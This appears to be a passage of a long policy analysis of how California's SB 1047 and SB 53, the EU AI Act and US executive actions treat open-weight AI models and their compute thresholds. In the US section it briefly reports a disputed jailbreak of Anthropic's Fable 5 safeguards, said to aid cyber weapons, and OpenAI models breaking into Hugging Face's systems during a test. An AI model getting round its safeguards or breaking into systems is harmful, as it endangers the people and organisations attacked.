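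The Assembly committee had doubted in June that this was possible. It relied on leaked figures, which it warned might be inaccurate, suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (small pieces of text). OpenAI had said that fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, roughly 200,000 tokens, was enough to start changing a model's behaviour. Under the bill, the original developer would have remained responsible until someone else added nearly a third of the computing used in the original training. A high fine-tuning threshold therefore protected people who modified a model by leaving more responsibility with the company that published it.

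The commentator accountableai, who was sympathetic to open models, wrote in *SB 1047* that many opponents had ignored the bill's dollar thresholds, which did exclude smaller firms. The more serious concern was that the bill would discourage companies such as Meta from publishing the most advanced models. The sponsors never resolved that objection, and perhaps they couldn't have. A law that restricts dangerous releases has to make a company hesitate to publish a model above the threshold if that model might be dangerous once anyone can modify it.

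### Newsom's veto

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected to the bill's threshold, which covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He questioned whether regulators should use cost and computing at all when they could assess a system's actual risks, and added that any framework had to keep pace with the technology.

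The sponsors had offered the cost floor to reassure developers that the law would leave smaller models alone. The governor, who had the final say, considered the floor a defect, and he had never promised developers that smaller models would be exempt.

But Newsom did not ask for a lower threshold. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them, and he worried about holding back innovation. A veto message is not a complete account of a governor's motives, and Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Still, the message shows that a governor could find the threshold arbitrary without being hostile to AI companies or open models.

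If the bill had already been law, a governor with these views could have pressed for a lower compute threshold, but he would have needed the Legislature's agreement to change the cost floor and cover models that cost less than $100 million to train. The strength of that protection would have depended on the Legislature, and the state Senate had passed an earlier version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1.

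The safety advocate thezvi objected to the veto in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that if the state lets companies develop dangerous systems and restricts only their use, it has no way to enforce the restrictions, particularly when the weights are open.

### SB 53 and open release

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any further training by its developer. It has no cost floor, but it places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

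The law does not ban the release of any model. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, because the definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for others to copy and modify. Anyone who deploys a frontier model must publish a short report that includes details such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk, which here means a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering. A start-up that adapts somebody else's open model appears to be exempt, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

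Large developers must also publish a safety framework and follow it, and can be fined up to $1 million for each violation. If a company's framework ruled out publishing the weights of a dangerous model, the state could fine it for publishing them. But the company can rewrite the framework, as Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

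No state official can change the thresholds alone. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether and how to update the three main definitions, including the revenue figure. Earlier versions of the bill let the Attorney General update a definition, as the struck text in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records that the drafters replaced this power with the annual recommendations to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Anthropic supported the bill.

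SB 1047 told the agency to cover models that posed a significant risk, so its compute threshold might have fallen as developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing. SB 53 instead tells the department to keep the definition focused on models "at the frontier" of development. If the leading models use more and more computing, that is a reason to raise the threshold, even if the models that fall below it are no safer than before. The Legislature acknowledges in the law's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". Developers of open models therefore can't treat their exemption as permanent.

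### The power to set and the power to recommend

An agency that can set a threshold can change it with whatever approval the law requires, which under SB 1047 was a vote of the board. If an agency can only recommend a change, a legislator has to introduce a bill, both chambers have to pass it, and the governor normally has to sign it. Opponents can block the change at any of these stages. If the Legislature does nothing, the threshold stays where it is, whereas SB 1047 required the agency to revisit the compute figures every year.

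Suppose, for illustration, that officials want to lower the threshold in 20 per cent of years, and the Legislature lowers it on its own initiative in another 3 per cent. If officials can set the threshold, the revision risk is 23 per cent a year, and the threshold has a 27 per cent chance of lasting five years. If they can only recommend changes, and the Legislature accepts half of their recommendations, the risk falls to 13 per cent a year. The chance of lasting five years rises to about 50 per cent, which is roughly where the developer in the earlier example breaks even. If the Legislature always followed the department's advice, the risk would be the same in both cases.

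The difference also matters mainly to developers of expensive models. The agency under SB 1047 could not have extended the rules to a company that trained its models from scratch for less than $100 million each, and the department under SB 53 cannot either. Under either bill, that would take new legislation.

The drawback of this stability is a slower response to real danger, since the department would have to wait for legislators to act even if the evidence were clear. The delay matters less under SB 53 than it would have under SB 1047, because lowering SB 53's threshold would only make more developers file reports and could not stop a release.

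Developers also have to consider what else the Legislature might attach to the same threshold. A company that accepts a definition because it brings only a reporting duty may later face audits or limits on release under the same definition. In February 2026, less than five months after SB 53 became law, Wiener predicted that the audit provisions he had given up could return under California's next governor, Broadband Breakfast reported. He was running for Congress at the time, so he might not be in the state Senate to decide.

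Part of his prediction soon came closer to coming true. In September 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. One creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and the other sets up a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) counts them among 22 major privacy and AI bills that Newsom signed from that year's session.

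None of that year's new laws seems to have changed SB 53's thresholds. In mid-September, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, an article in the Argentine newspaper La Nación, still gave them as 10²⁶ operations and $500 million. The Department of Technology had not filed any recommendations by early August, according to the state's register entry, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The first set is due by 1 January 2027, a few days before a new governor takes office. Unless federal law overrides SB 53 first, that governor will decide whether to sign any changes the Legislature passes in response.

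## The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, leaves more to officials than California's SB 53 does. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, can extend the Act's strictest duties for AI models to more open models in three ways without a new law. The Act applies to developers anywhere who put a model on the EU market, including by uploading its weights to a public site for download in the EU.

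### What open models are exempt from

The relevant rules cover general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10²³ FLOP to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Center for AI Safety wanted strict rules at the same threshold in 2023, but the EU mainly requires paperwork at that level.

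*Article 53*, in the European Commission's official copy, requires developers to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights along with information about its architecture and use, don't have to keep the documentation, inform those companies, or appoint a representative. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the data summary, because the weights reveal little about the training data.

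A model qualifies only if its licence lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it without paying. In the Commission's view, a licence fails this test if it forbids commercial use or requires companies to get extra permission once they reach a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences have such a user threshold, so the Llama models probably don't qualify, even though anyone can download their weights.

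A model that does qualify loses the exemption if it counts as posing "systemic risk".

### Systemic risk and the 10²⁵ presumption

*Article 51* classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but a model below that threshold can still meet the definition.

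This threshold compares a model with the best models of the day, so it does not quite measure danger. The European Commission does not consider it "a fixed level of capabilities" and expects it to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. A harmless model could therefore exceed it by being very advanced, although its developer may try to show that it poses no systemic risk. A dangerous model might fall below it as the leading models improve. In the abstract of *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), the legal scholar Samuel Carey objects that the Act makes systemic risk a "flexible yet uncertain legal category" instead of resolving the uncertainty.

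Some models with public weights already exceed 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* cites an estimate by Austria's regulator that Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train the largest Llama 3 model. Meta released the model before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, so it has a transitional period.

Developers of systemic-risk models must test them for dangerous weaknesses, assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. The Act does not prohibit them from publishing the weights, but doing so makes it hard to keep reducing the risks. How a developer releases a model can also affect its classification. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* lists release strategy and the possibility of removing safeguards among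 the factors the Act recognises as influencing systemic risk.

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Classification therefore matters more under the AI Act than under SB 53.

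### Three ways to cover more models

| Route | Who decides | Who can object | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act changing the threshold | The Commission, after consulting national experts | The European Parliament or the Council, either of which can block it | Three months, extendable by three |
| Designation of a single model | The Commission, alone or after an alert from its scientific panel | The developer, by suing or by asking for a reassessment | Two months to sue; six months' wait before asking for a reassessment |
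| New guidelines on what the Act means | The Commission | Nobody has a veto, but the EU's courts can reject the interpretation | No fixed period |

The European Commission can use a delegated act to change details of a law when lawmakers have given it that power. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold whenever this is necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Such progress could justify raising the threshold to keep up with the leading developers, as under SB 53, or lowering it if others can match them with less computing. *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission's 2024 answers to common questions, describes the aim as continuing to single out the most advanced models.

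Under *Chapter XI*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission first consults experts from each member state. It then adopts the act and notifies Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments. Under the EU's treaties, an objection needs a majority of all members of Parliament, including those who don't vote, or a qualified majority of governments. If neither institution objects in time, the new threshold applies, whereas a recommendation under SB 53 has no effect unless the Legislature acts on it.

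Parliament or the Council can also take this power away from the Commission at any time, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 97*. The power lasts five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it, as activeMind.legal's *Article 97* shows. But revoking it leaves earlier changes in force, so a new Parliament that disliked a lower threshold would need the Commission to adopt another delegated act or propose a new law to restore the old one.

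The European Commission designates models one at a time. *Article 52*, in the Commission's copy, lets it do so on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reported on 31 July that the panel had 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which include a model's size, training data, computing, benchmark results, number of users and reach in the EU market. The Commission advises that a model's autonomy or tool use can be decisive. The Act sets no weights for the criteria, so officials can rely heavily on one of them. Parliament and the Council can block changes to the list of criteria, but not the designation of a model.

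Guidelines are the quickest to change. The Commission consulted the public on the current version for a month in spring 2025, showed member states a draft on 30 June and published the final text on 18 July. After the consultation, it raised the computing threshold for identifying a general-purpose model because it had decided that the earlier threshold covered research models that should be outside the Act. This helped small developers, but the Commission could lower the threshold again without anyone else's vote. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, noted that the Commission had changed its position on several points between the draft and the final text, and that the guidelines would probably change further.

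The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer who disagrees with them may have to risk a fine to find out who is right.

### An open model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations

Suppose a company publishes an open-weight model that took 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. This is 20 per cent below the presumption's threshold, and the company relies on the open-source exemption.

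The Commission could adopt a delegated act that lowers the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴. The company would have three to six months to persuade Parliament or the Council to object. If it failed, it would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the new condition. In the same notification, it could argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and could support this with benchmark scores well below the leaders'. The Commission does not accept existing safeguards as a reason to avoid classification. The company would have the burden of proof, and the duties would apply while officials considered its case. Before rejecting its arguments, the Commission would have to send it a draft decision, let it see the file and hear its reply. The company could challenge a rejection in court.

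Alternatively, the threshold could stay at 10²⁵ and the scientific panel could warn that this model finds software flaws as well as the best closed models do. If the Commission then designated the model, the exemption would end as soon as the company received the decision. The company would have two months to sue, and the duties would apply in the meantime unless the court suspended them. It could also request a reassessment after six months, but it would need "objective, detailed and new reasons" that had arisen since the decision, so repeating that the original decision was wrong would not be enough.

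Even without changes, the guidelines could bring the model under the presumption. Suppose the company improves its model with another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training. The Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model, so the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the presumption would apply. A company that counted the two releases separately would think both were below the threshold. If it planned the extra training in advance, it would have to notify the Commission before the training finished. It could instead keep the extra training below 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, argue that the improved model still isn't among the most advanced, or ask a court to reject the Commission's definition of a model.

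A different rule applies if another company does the extra training. That company becomes responsible for the modified version if it uses more than a third of the original computing, which here is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Act doesn't specify a fraction, so the Commission chose this one, and it says its approach may change.

### What the Commission had done by late 2026

The threshold in the European Commission's copy of Article 51 was still 10²⁵ on 23 November 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended other parts of the Act that summer, did not change it, and there was no public sign of a proposal to do so. The Commission's research centre had studied the compute thresholds in one of six reports from October 2025, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025). But MLex's summary of the Commission's priorities for 2026, *EU Commission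 sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, included procedural rules for general-purpose models and did not mention the threshold.

The Commission also appears not to have designated any open-weight model as having systemic risk. Article 52 requires it to publish a list of such models, but no official list seems to have appeared.

Enforcement had begun cautiously. In late August the Commission asked more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, about their safety and security measures. It was still reviewing the replies in October, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), which noted that being asked for this information does not imply wrongdoing.

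In July, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post and urged officials to use their powers more actively, as 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese news outlet Yicai. Benifei was talking about enforcement, not the threshold. Still, some members of Parliament may want wider coverage, so developers may not be able to count on Parliament to block a lower threshold.

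### Whether a procedure is worth more than a number

The Commission could lower the threshold without breaking a promise, because the Act has allowed for changes to the figure from the start. Developers instead have a procedure that sets out who may change the threshold, what the Commission must consider and where they can appeal. That is more than they can learn from Amodei's phrase "sufficiently capable".

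Parts of this procedure are also harder to repeal than the figure of 10²⁵. That figure is in an ordinary EU law, which lawmakers can amend fairly quickly. For example, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), and it took effect the following July. By contrast, the right to challenge a Commission decision in court comes from the EU's treaties, which can change only if every member state agrees.

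But the procedure gives the least protection where the Commission can act fastest, which is in designating individual models. If officials are worried about one open model, the Commission can designate it at once instead of lowering the threshold for everyone and risking a parliamentary veto. The developer could sue, but EU judges usually defer to the Commission on complex technical questions unless it has made a manifest error. Such an error would be hard to prove because the criteria in Annex XIII are so broad.

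Invented numbers can show how effective the procedure would have to be. Suppose that in 5 per cent of years there is good evidence for covering more open models, and that in another 15 per cent the Commission wants to cover more without good evidence. If the procedure stops none of these unjustified changes, the existing coverage has a 33 per cent chance of lasting five years. The chance rises to 44 per cent if the procedure stops a third of them, and to 59 per cent if it stops two thirds. The developer in the earlier example needs at least a 50 per cent chance to break even, so the procedure would have to stop about half of the unjustified changes.

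A threshold that only lawmakers could change would suit this developer equally well if they changed it in no more than about 13 per cent of years. The Act's procedure, however, lets the Commission respond to real danger without waiting for a new law. No one knows whether it would also stop half of the unjustified changes, because neither Parliament nor the courts have yet had to review a lower threshold or the designation of an open model.

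## United States executive policy on open weights, 2023 to 2026

While Congress debated bills, presidents and the Commerce Department made federal policy on open weights on their own. They had no procedure like the EU's for changing a threshold, and each administration could reverse most earlier policy. Their policies neither stopped developers from publishing model weights nor gave them a lasting right to do so.

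| Instrument | Author | Treatment of open weights | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | President Biden | Asked for a report | 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025 |
| Report on open weights | Commerce Department | Advised monitoring, not restriction | Published July 2024; never binding |
| Export rule on chips and closed weights | Commerce Department | Exempted published weights | 13 January to 13 May 2025 |
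| AI Action Plan | Trump administration | Encouraged open models | Since July 2025; not binding |
| Executive Order 14409 | President Trump | No separate treatment | Since 2 June 2026 |
| Letter to Anthropic | Commerce Secretary Lutnick | None; it covered two closed models | 12 to 30 June 2026 |
| Framework for reviewing new models | White House | Left out open models | Shown to companies on 4 August 2026, with an extension to open models already under discussion |

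### Advice to keep watching

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. According to the order (Federal Register, 2023), making model weights public can bring both "substantial benefits to innovation" and "substantial security risks", including the removal of safeguards. The order gave the Commerce Department 270 days to consult the public and recommend a policy, but did not restrict open release.

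The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) handled this work, and it also received the Center for AI Safety's strict draft rules in 2023. In July 2024 it recommended that the government watch for risks but leave current open models unrestricted (NTIA, 2024). It did not promise that they would stay unrestricted. The agency found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to conclude that they would never be appropriate.

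NTIA wanted officials to choose warning signs for each risk, set a threshold for each sign and prepare possible responses. Officials would get early notice from closed models, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. NTIA called the time in between the "policymaking runway" and wanted officials to act before it ran out. On AISI's figures from July 2026, the runway for cyberattack abilities was about four to seven months.

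Under a scheme like this, developers could have known in advance what evidence would lead to restrictions. But NTIA left the thresholds for later and admitted that the government could not yet monitor many of the risks. It also gave an example of how quickly a definition can become outdated. Biden's order had described the models of concern as having tens of billions of parameters, the numbers that make up a model's weights, but Meta's Llama 3 8B, released after the order with only 8 billion, beat the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 on several benchmarks.

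NTIA suggested that if officials ever decided to restrict weights, they might be able to use existing powers, such as those under export law.

### An exemption that lasted four months

On 13 January 2025, in Biden's last full week in office, the Commerce Department published a rule that limited exports of advanced chips and of the closed weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule exempted weights that anyone could download, which left most open-source development outside the controls, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* observes. The department reasoned that the benefits of publishing weights "currently outweigh" the risks, which left it room to judge later models differently. The exemption also has a practical basis, since nobody can contain a model's spread after its developer has published it, as Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos,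 But Major Questions Remain*.

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to Lewis Brisbois' *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* (2026). On 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the export rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. The department complained that the rule "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

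The exemption for open weights lost force along with the rule. This did not hurt developers at the time, because the department no longer enforced the control it had exempted them from. But they could not expect the exemption to protect them if a later official imposed a new control.

In July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI Action Plan that encouraged open models and left the decision to release weights with developers. The administration saw American open models as a source of influence abroad, a view that *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) summarizes as "a matter of geostrategic value". The plan guided agencies, but developers could not enforce it in court.

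### A review that developers could decline

By spring 2026 the hacking abilities of the newest models had made the administration more interested in oversight. Trump was due to sign an oversight order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after technology executives objected. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters, according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026). Earlier drafts had proposed 90 days of government access to a model before its release. The version he signed on 2 June proposed 30, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

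Under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides how strong a model's cyber abilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind that decision are classified. Developers may give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Trump gave officials 60 days to work out the details.

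One clause gives open developers less protection than it appears to. It provides that nothing in the section on reviews authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing or releasing models. But other clauses leave intact every power that agencies already hold by law, and rule out any right that a company could enforce against the government. Trump had declined to create a new licensing power but kept the existing powers, and his Commerce Secretary used one of them ten days later.

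### The letter of 12 June

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, both of which were closed. Fable 5 was a version of Mythos 5 for general use, in which Anthropic had blocked cybersecurity tasks. Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to the Bloomberg story in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The order applied to foreign nationals inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

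Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone within hours. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

This order did not cover open weights, but it matters for them because officials took a power designed for other purposes and applied it to AI models overnight, without a new law or a public rule.

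Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restriction was necessary. He cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in countries including China, Russia and Venezuela, and a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. He did not identify any military-intelligence use that the two models made possible.

One explanation came from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. He said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that could help someone make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Reddie reports that the warning came from an Amazon researcher and reached officials through Amazon's chief executive,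 Andy Jassy.

Anthropic disputed nearly all of this. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that officials had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. It also said it had spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government, AISI and others, and nobody had found a method that bypassed them broadly.

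The government had not published its evidence, so outsiders could not tell whether Sacks or Anthropic was right. Sacks's account would mean that officials restricted a dangerous model after its developer refused to act, while Anthropic's would mean that they shut down one company's product for an ability its competitors were still selling. Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on models with comparable cyber skills, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier decision to expel Anthropic. A political motive is therefore plausible, though nobody has shown that it drove the decision.

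In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June whether other public models had the same ability, "including open weight models", and whether the department had tested all of them against the same standard. They also asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem first, and what it would take to lift the order. Legislators were asking, after the order was issued, for details that a capability threshold would have to specify in advance.

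Earlier that month Amodei had argued in an essay that the government should be able to block models if outside assessors found their risks unacceptable. He had also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". On 12 June Anthropic repeated that it supported such a power as part of a fair and transparent process set by statute, and complained that this order did not follow one. Officials thus blocked two models from a leading safety advocate without meeting the conditions it had proposed.

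### Whether hosted access is an export

Export controls cover software and technical information as well as goods. Under the deemed-export rule, someone who gives controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is treated as having exported it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department normally changes these controls by publishing a rule. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on that company immediately, without public notice or comment. Officials had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

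An exported chip clearly crosses the border, but when someone uses Fable 5, only the question and answer travel over the internet, while the weights stay on servers that Anthropic controls. Harvard Law Review argued that treating this as a release of the technology is "a considerable stretch". The department explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

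The department's best reply may be to point to distillation, in which a rival copies much of a model's ability by collecting its answers. If that is possible, access to a model gives away more than any single answer does. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of copying its models this way. Harvard Law Review answered with an analogy to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version.

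Rozenshtein suggested another theory, that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information needed to develop a regulated cyber tool. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user receives the answer. But Lutnick's letter covered the two models as a whole and did not mention particular answers. Rozenshtein also thought a ban on all foreign access would be justified only if Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

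In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless set out the case for the government, which was that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if officials believed a jailbreak would give foreigners a dangerous ability, it was prudent to stop access first and argue about the technical details later. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* agreed that the government can control software, but said it was new to take rules about transferring an identifiable item and apply them to a service that people can use continuously from anywhere.

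A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and the government lifted the order a week later.

The arguments about hosting offer little help to developers of open models, because anyone who publishes weights hands over the technology itself. Rozenshtein considers weights the cleanest fit for export law. An open developer would instead need to argue that the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, or that publishing is protected speech. The first argument is strongest after release, when copies have spread and a restriction would achieve little. Officials worried about an open model therefore have a reason to act before its release, and the June letter showed that they can do so within a day.

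### How the order ended

Lutnick relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign staff. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time" and to tighten the licence requirement again if circumstances changed. He also noted that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on standards for its releases, but did not say what that involved.

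On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. OpenAI had complained that government reviews of its model were not sustainable. The June order had made such reviews voluntary, but OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because a competitor had just lost its two best products.

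The government lifted its export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, but Anthropic still did not offer Mythos 5 to everyone. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company said it had clearance to release the model to American organisations and would coordinate with the government on access for others, including foreign partners.

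A gradual return like this is possible only for a closed model. An open developer that gave its weights only to approved organisations would no longer be releasing an open model, so its negotiations with officials would probably be about whether it could publish the weights at all.

### Chinese open models and a measure that stalled

In July the administration turned its attention to Chinese open models, and officials complained more about theft than danger. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) treats the remark as part of a trade dispute. Lawfare reported that Bessent also said sanctions were "on the table". Other officials hinted at export controls in retaliation for alleged distillation, according to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight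 Models*.

The administration had been considering such measures since 2025, the year it published its plan in favour of open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a draft order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. It also reports that the Commerce Department considered adding Chinese developers to the Entity List, which would have barred Americans from accessing their models without a licence.

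None of this would technically have broken the promise to restrict only dangerous models if officials had justified it as a response to copying or unfair trade. But the reason would have made little difference to a hospital that had built its systems on a Chinese open model.

In early August the New York Times reported that officials had drafted a measure against Chinese open models and that others in the government had stopped it. By then hundreds of companies and organisations had signed the industry letter against broad restrictions. Mitchell reported that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, had also met Trump, Bessent and Lutnick in the last days of July. Nvidia is a leading American developer of open models and the largest seller of AI chips. This lobbying may have helped stop the draft, but the timing alone does not prove it.

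### The framework that nobody could read

On 4 August the White House showed companies the review framework that Trump had ordered in June. It covered closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, but according to Axios it did not clearly define either condition. It excluded open models and specified that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after their release. During the 30-day review, companies would have to store a covered model under high security, limit their own employees' access and log everyone who used it.

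The White House did not plan to publish its framework for evaluating AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not have "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, filed a freedom of information request for the text.

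Lambert had predicted in July that reviews would burden open models more. The framework instead burdened closed models more, at least at first, since only their makers had to think about a review. This may have had little to do with how dangerous open models are. Joseph Hoefer of Monument Advocacy, a lobbying firm, told Axios that the framework was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3. An unnamed source familiar with the discussions said it relies on companies wanting the government's favour, which China does not care about. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought the administration feared domination by a few closed AI companies more than Chinese competition. Either reason could quickly stop applying, for instance if officials found a mandatory tool or an open model played a part in a serious attack.

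The protection was also weak in other ways. An exemption from a voluntary review is worth little because companies can refuse the review. The sentence about models already released does not cover future ones, and developers cannot easily rely on a document they have never seen. By 5 August, Mitchell was reporting that officials had told companies at the same meeting that they might later extend the framework to open models.

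If they do, much will depend on how officials interpret "state of the art". If it means the best models of any kind, open models would stay outside the framework until one caught up with the closed leaders. But if officials apply the phrase separately to open models, the best open model will always be covered, even if it is a year behind and has no ability that closed products don't already offer. The second reading would produce the result Lambert feared, and because the framework is not public, outsiders might not learn of the change until it affected a release.

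### From August to December

In late September, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only at the right chokepoints. The Commerce Department's November rule on overseas data centres applies at one such chokepoint, because it affects the next Chinese models but not those already published.

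Responsibility within the government was also shifting. In early October, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force, Gizmodo reported. A president can redirect or abolish such an office without asking Congress. The appointment did not itself change the rules for releasing open weights, but an intelligence chief may view them differently from a Commerce Department that wants to sell American technology abroad.

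By early December the administration had still not restricted the release of open models.

### Three years without a restriction

The developer in the earlier example needs at least a 50 per cent chance that nothing will change for five years, and three years without a restriction are weak evidence for that. An open developer could still reasonably find this history reassuring. Two presidents disagreed about most of AI policy, but neither restricted open release, and officials stopped at least one measure against Chinese models before it took effect.

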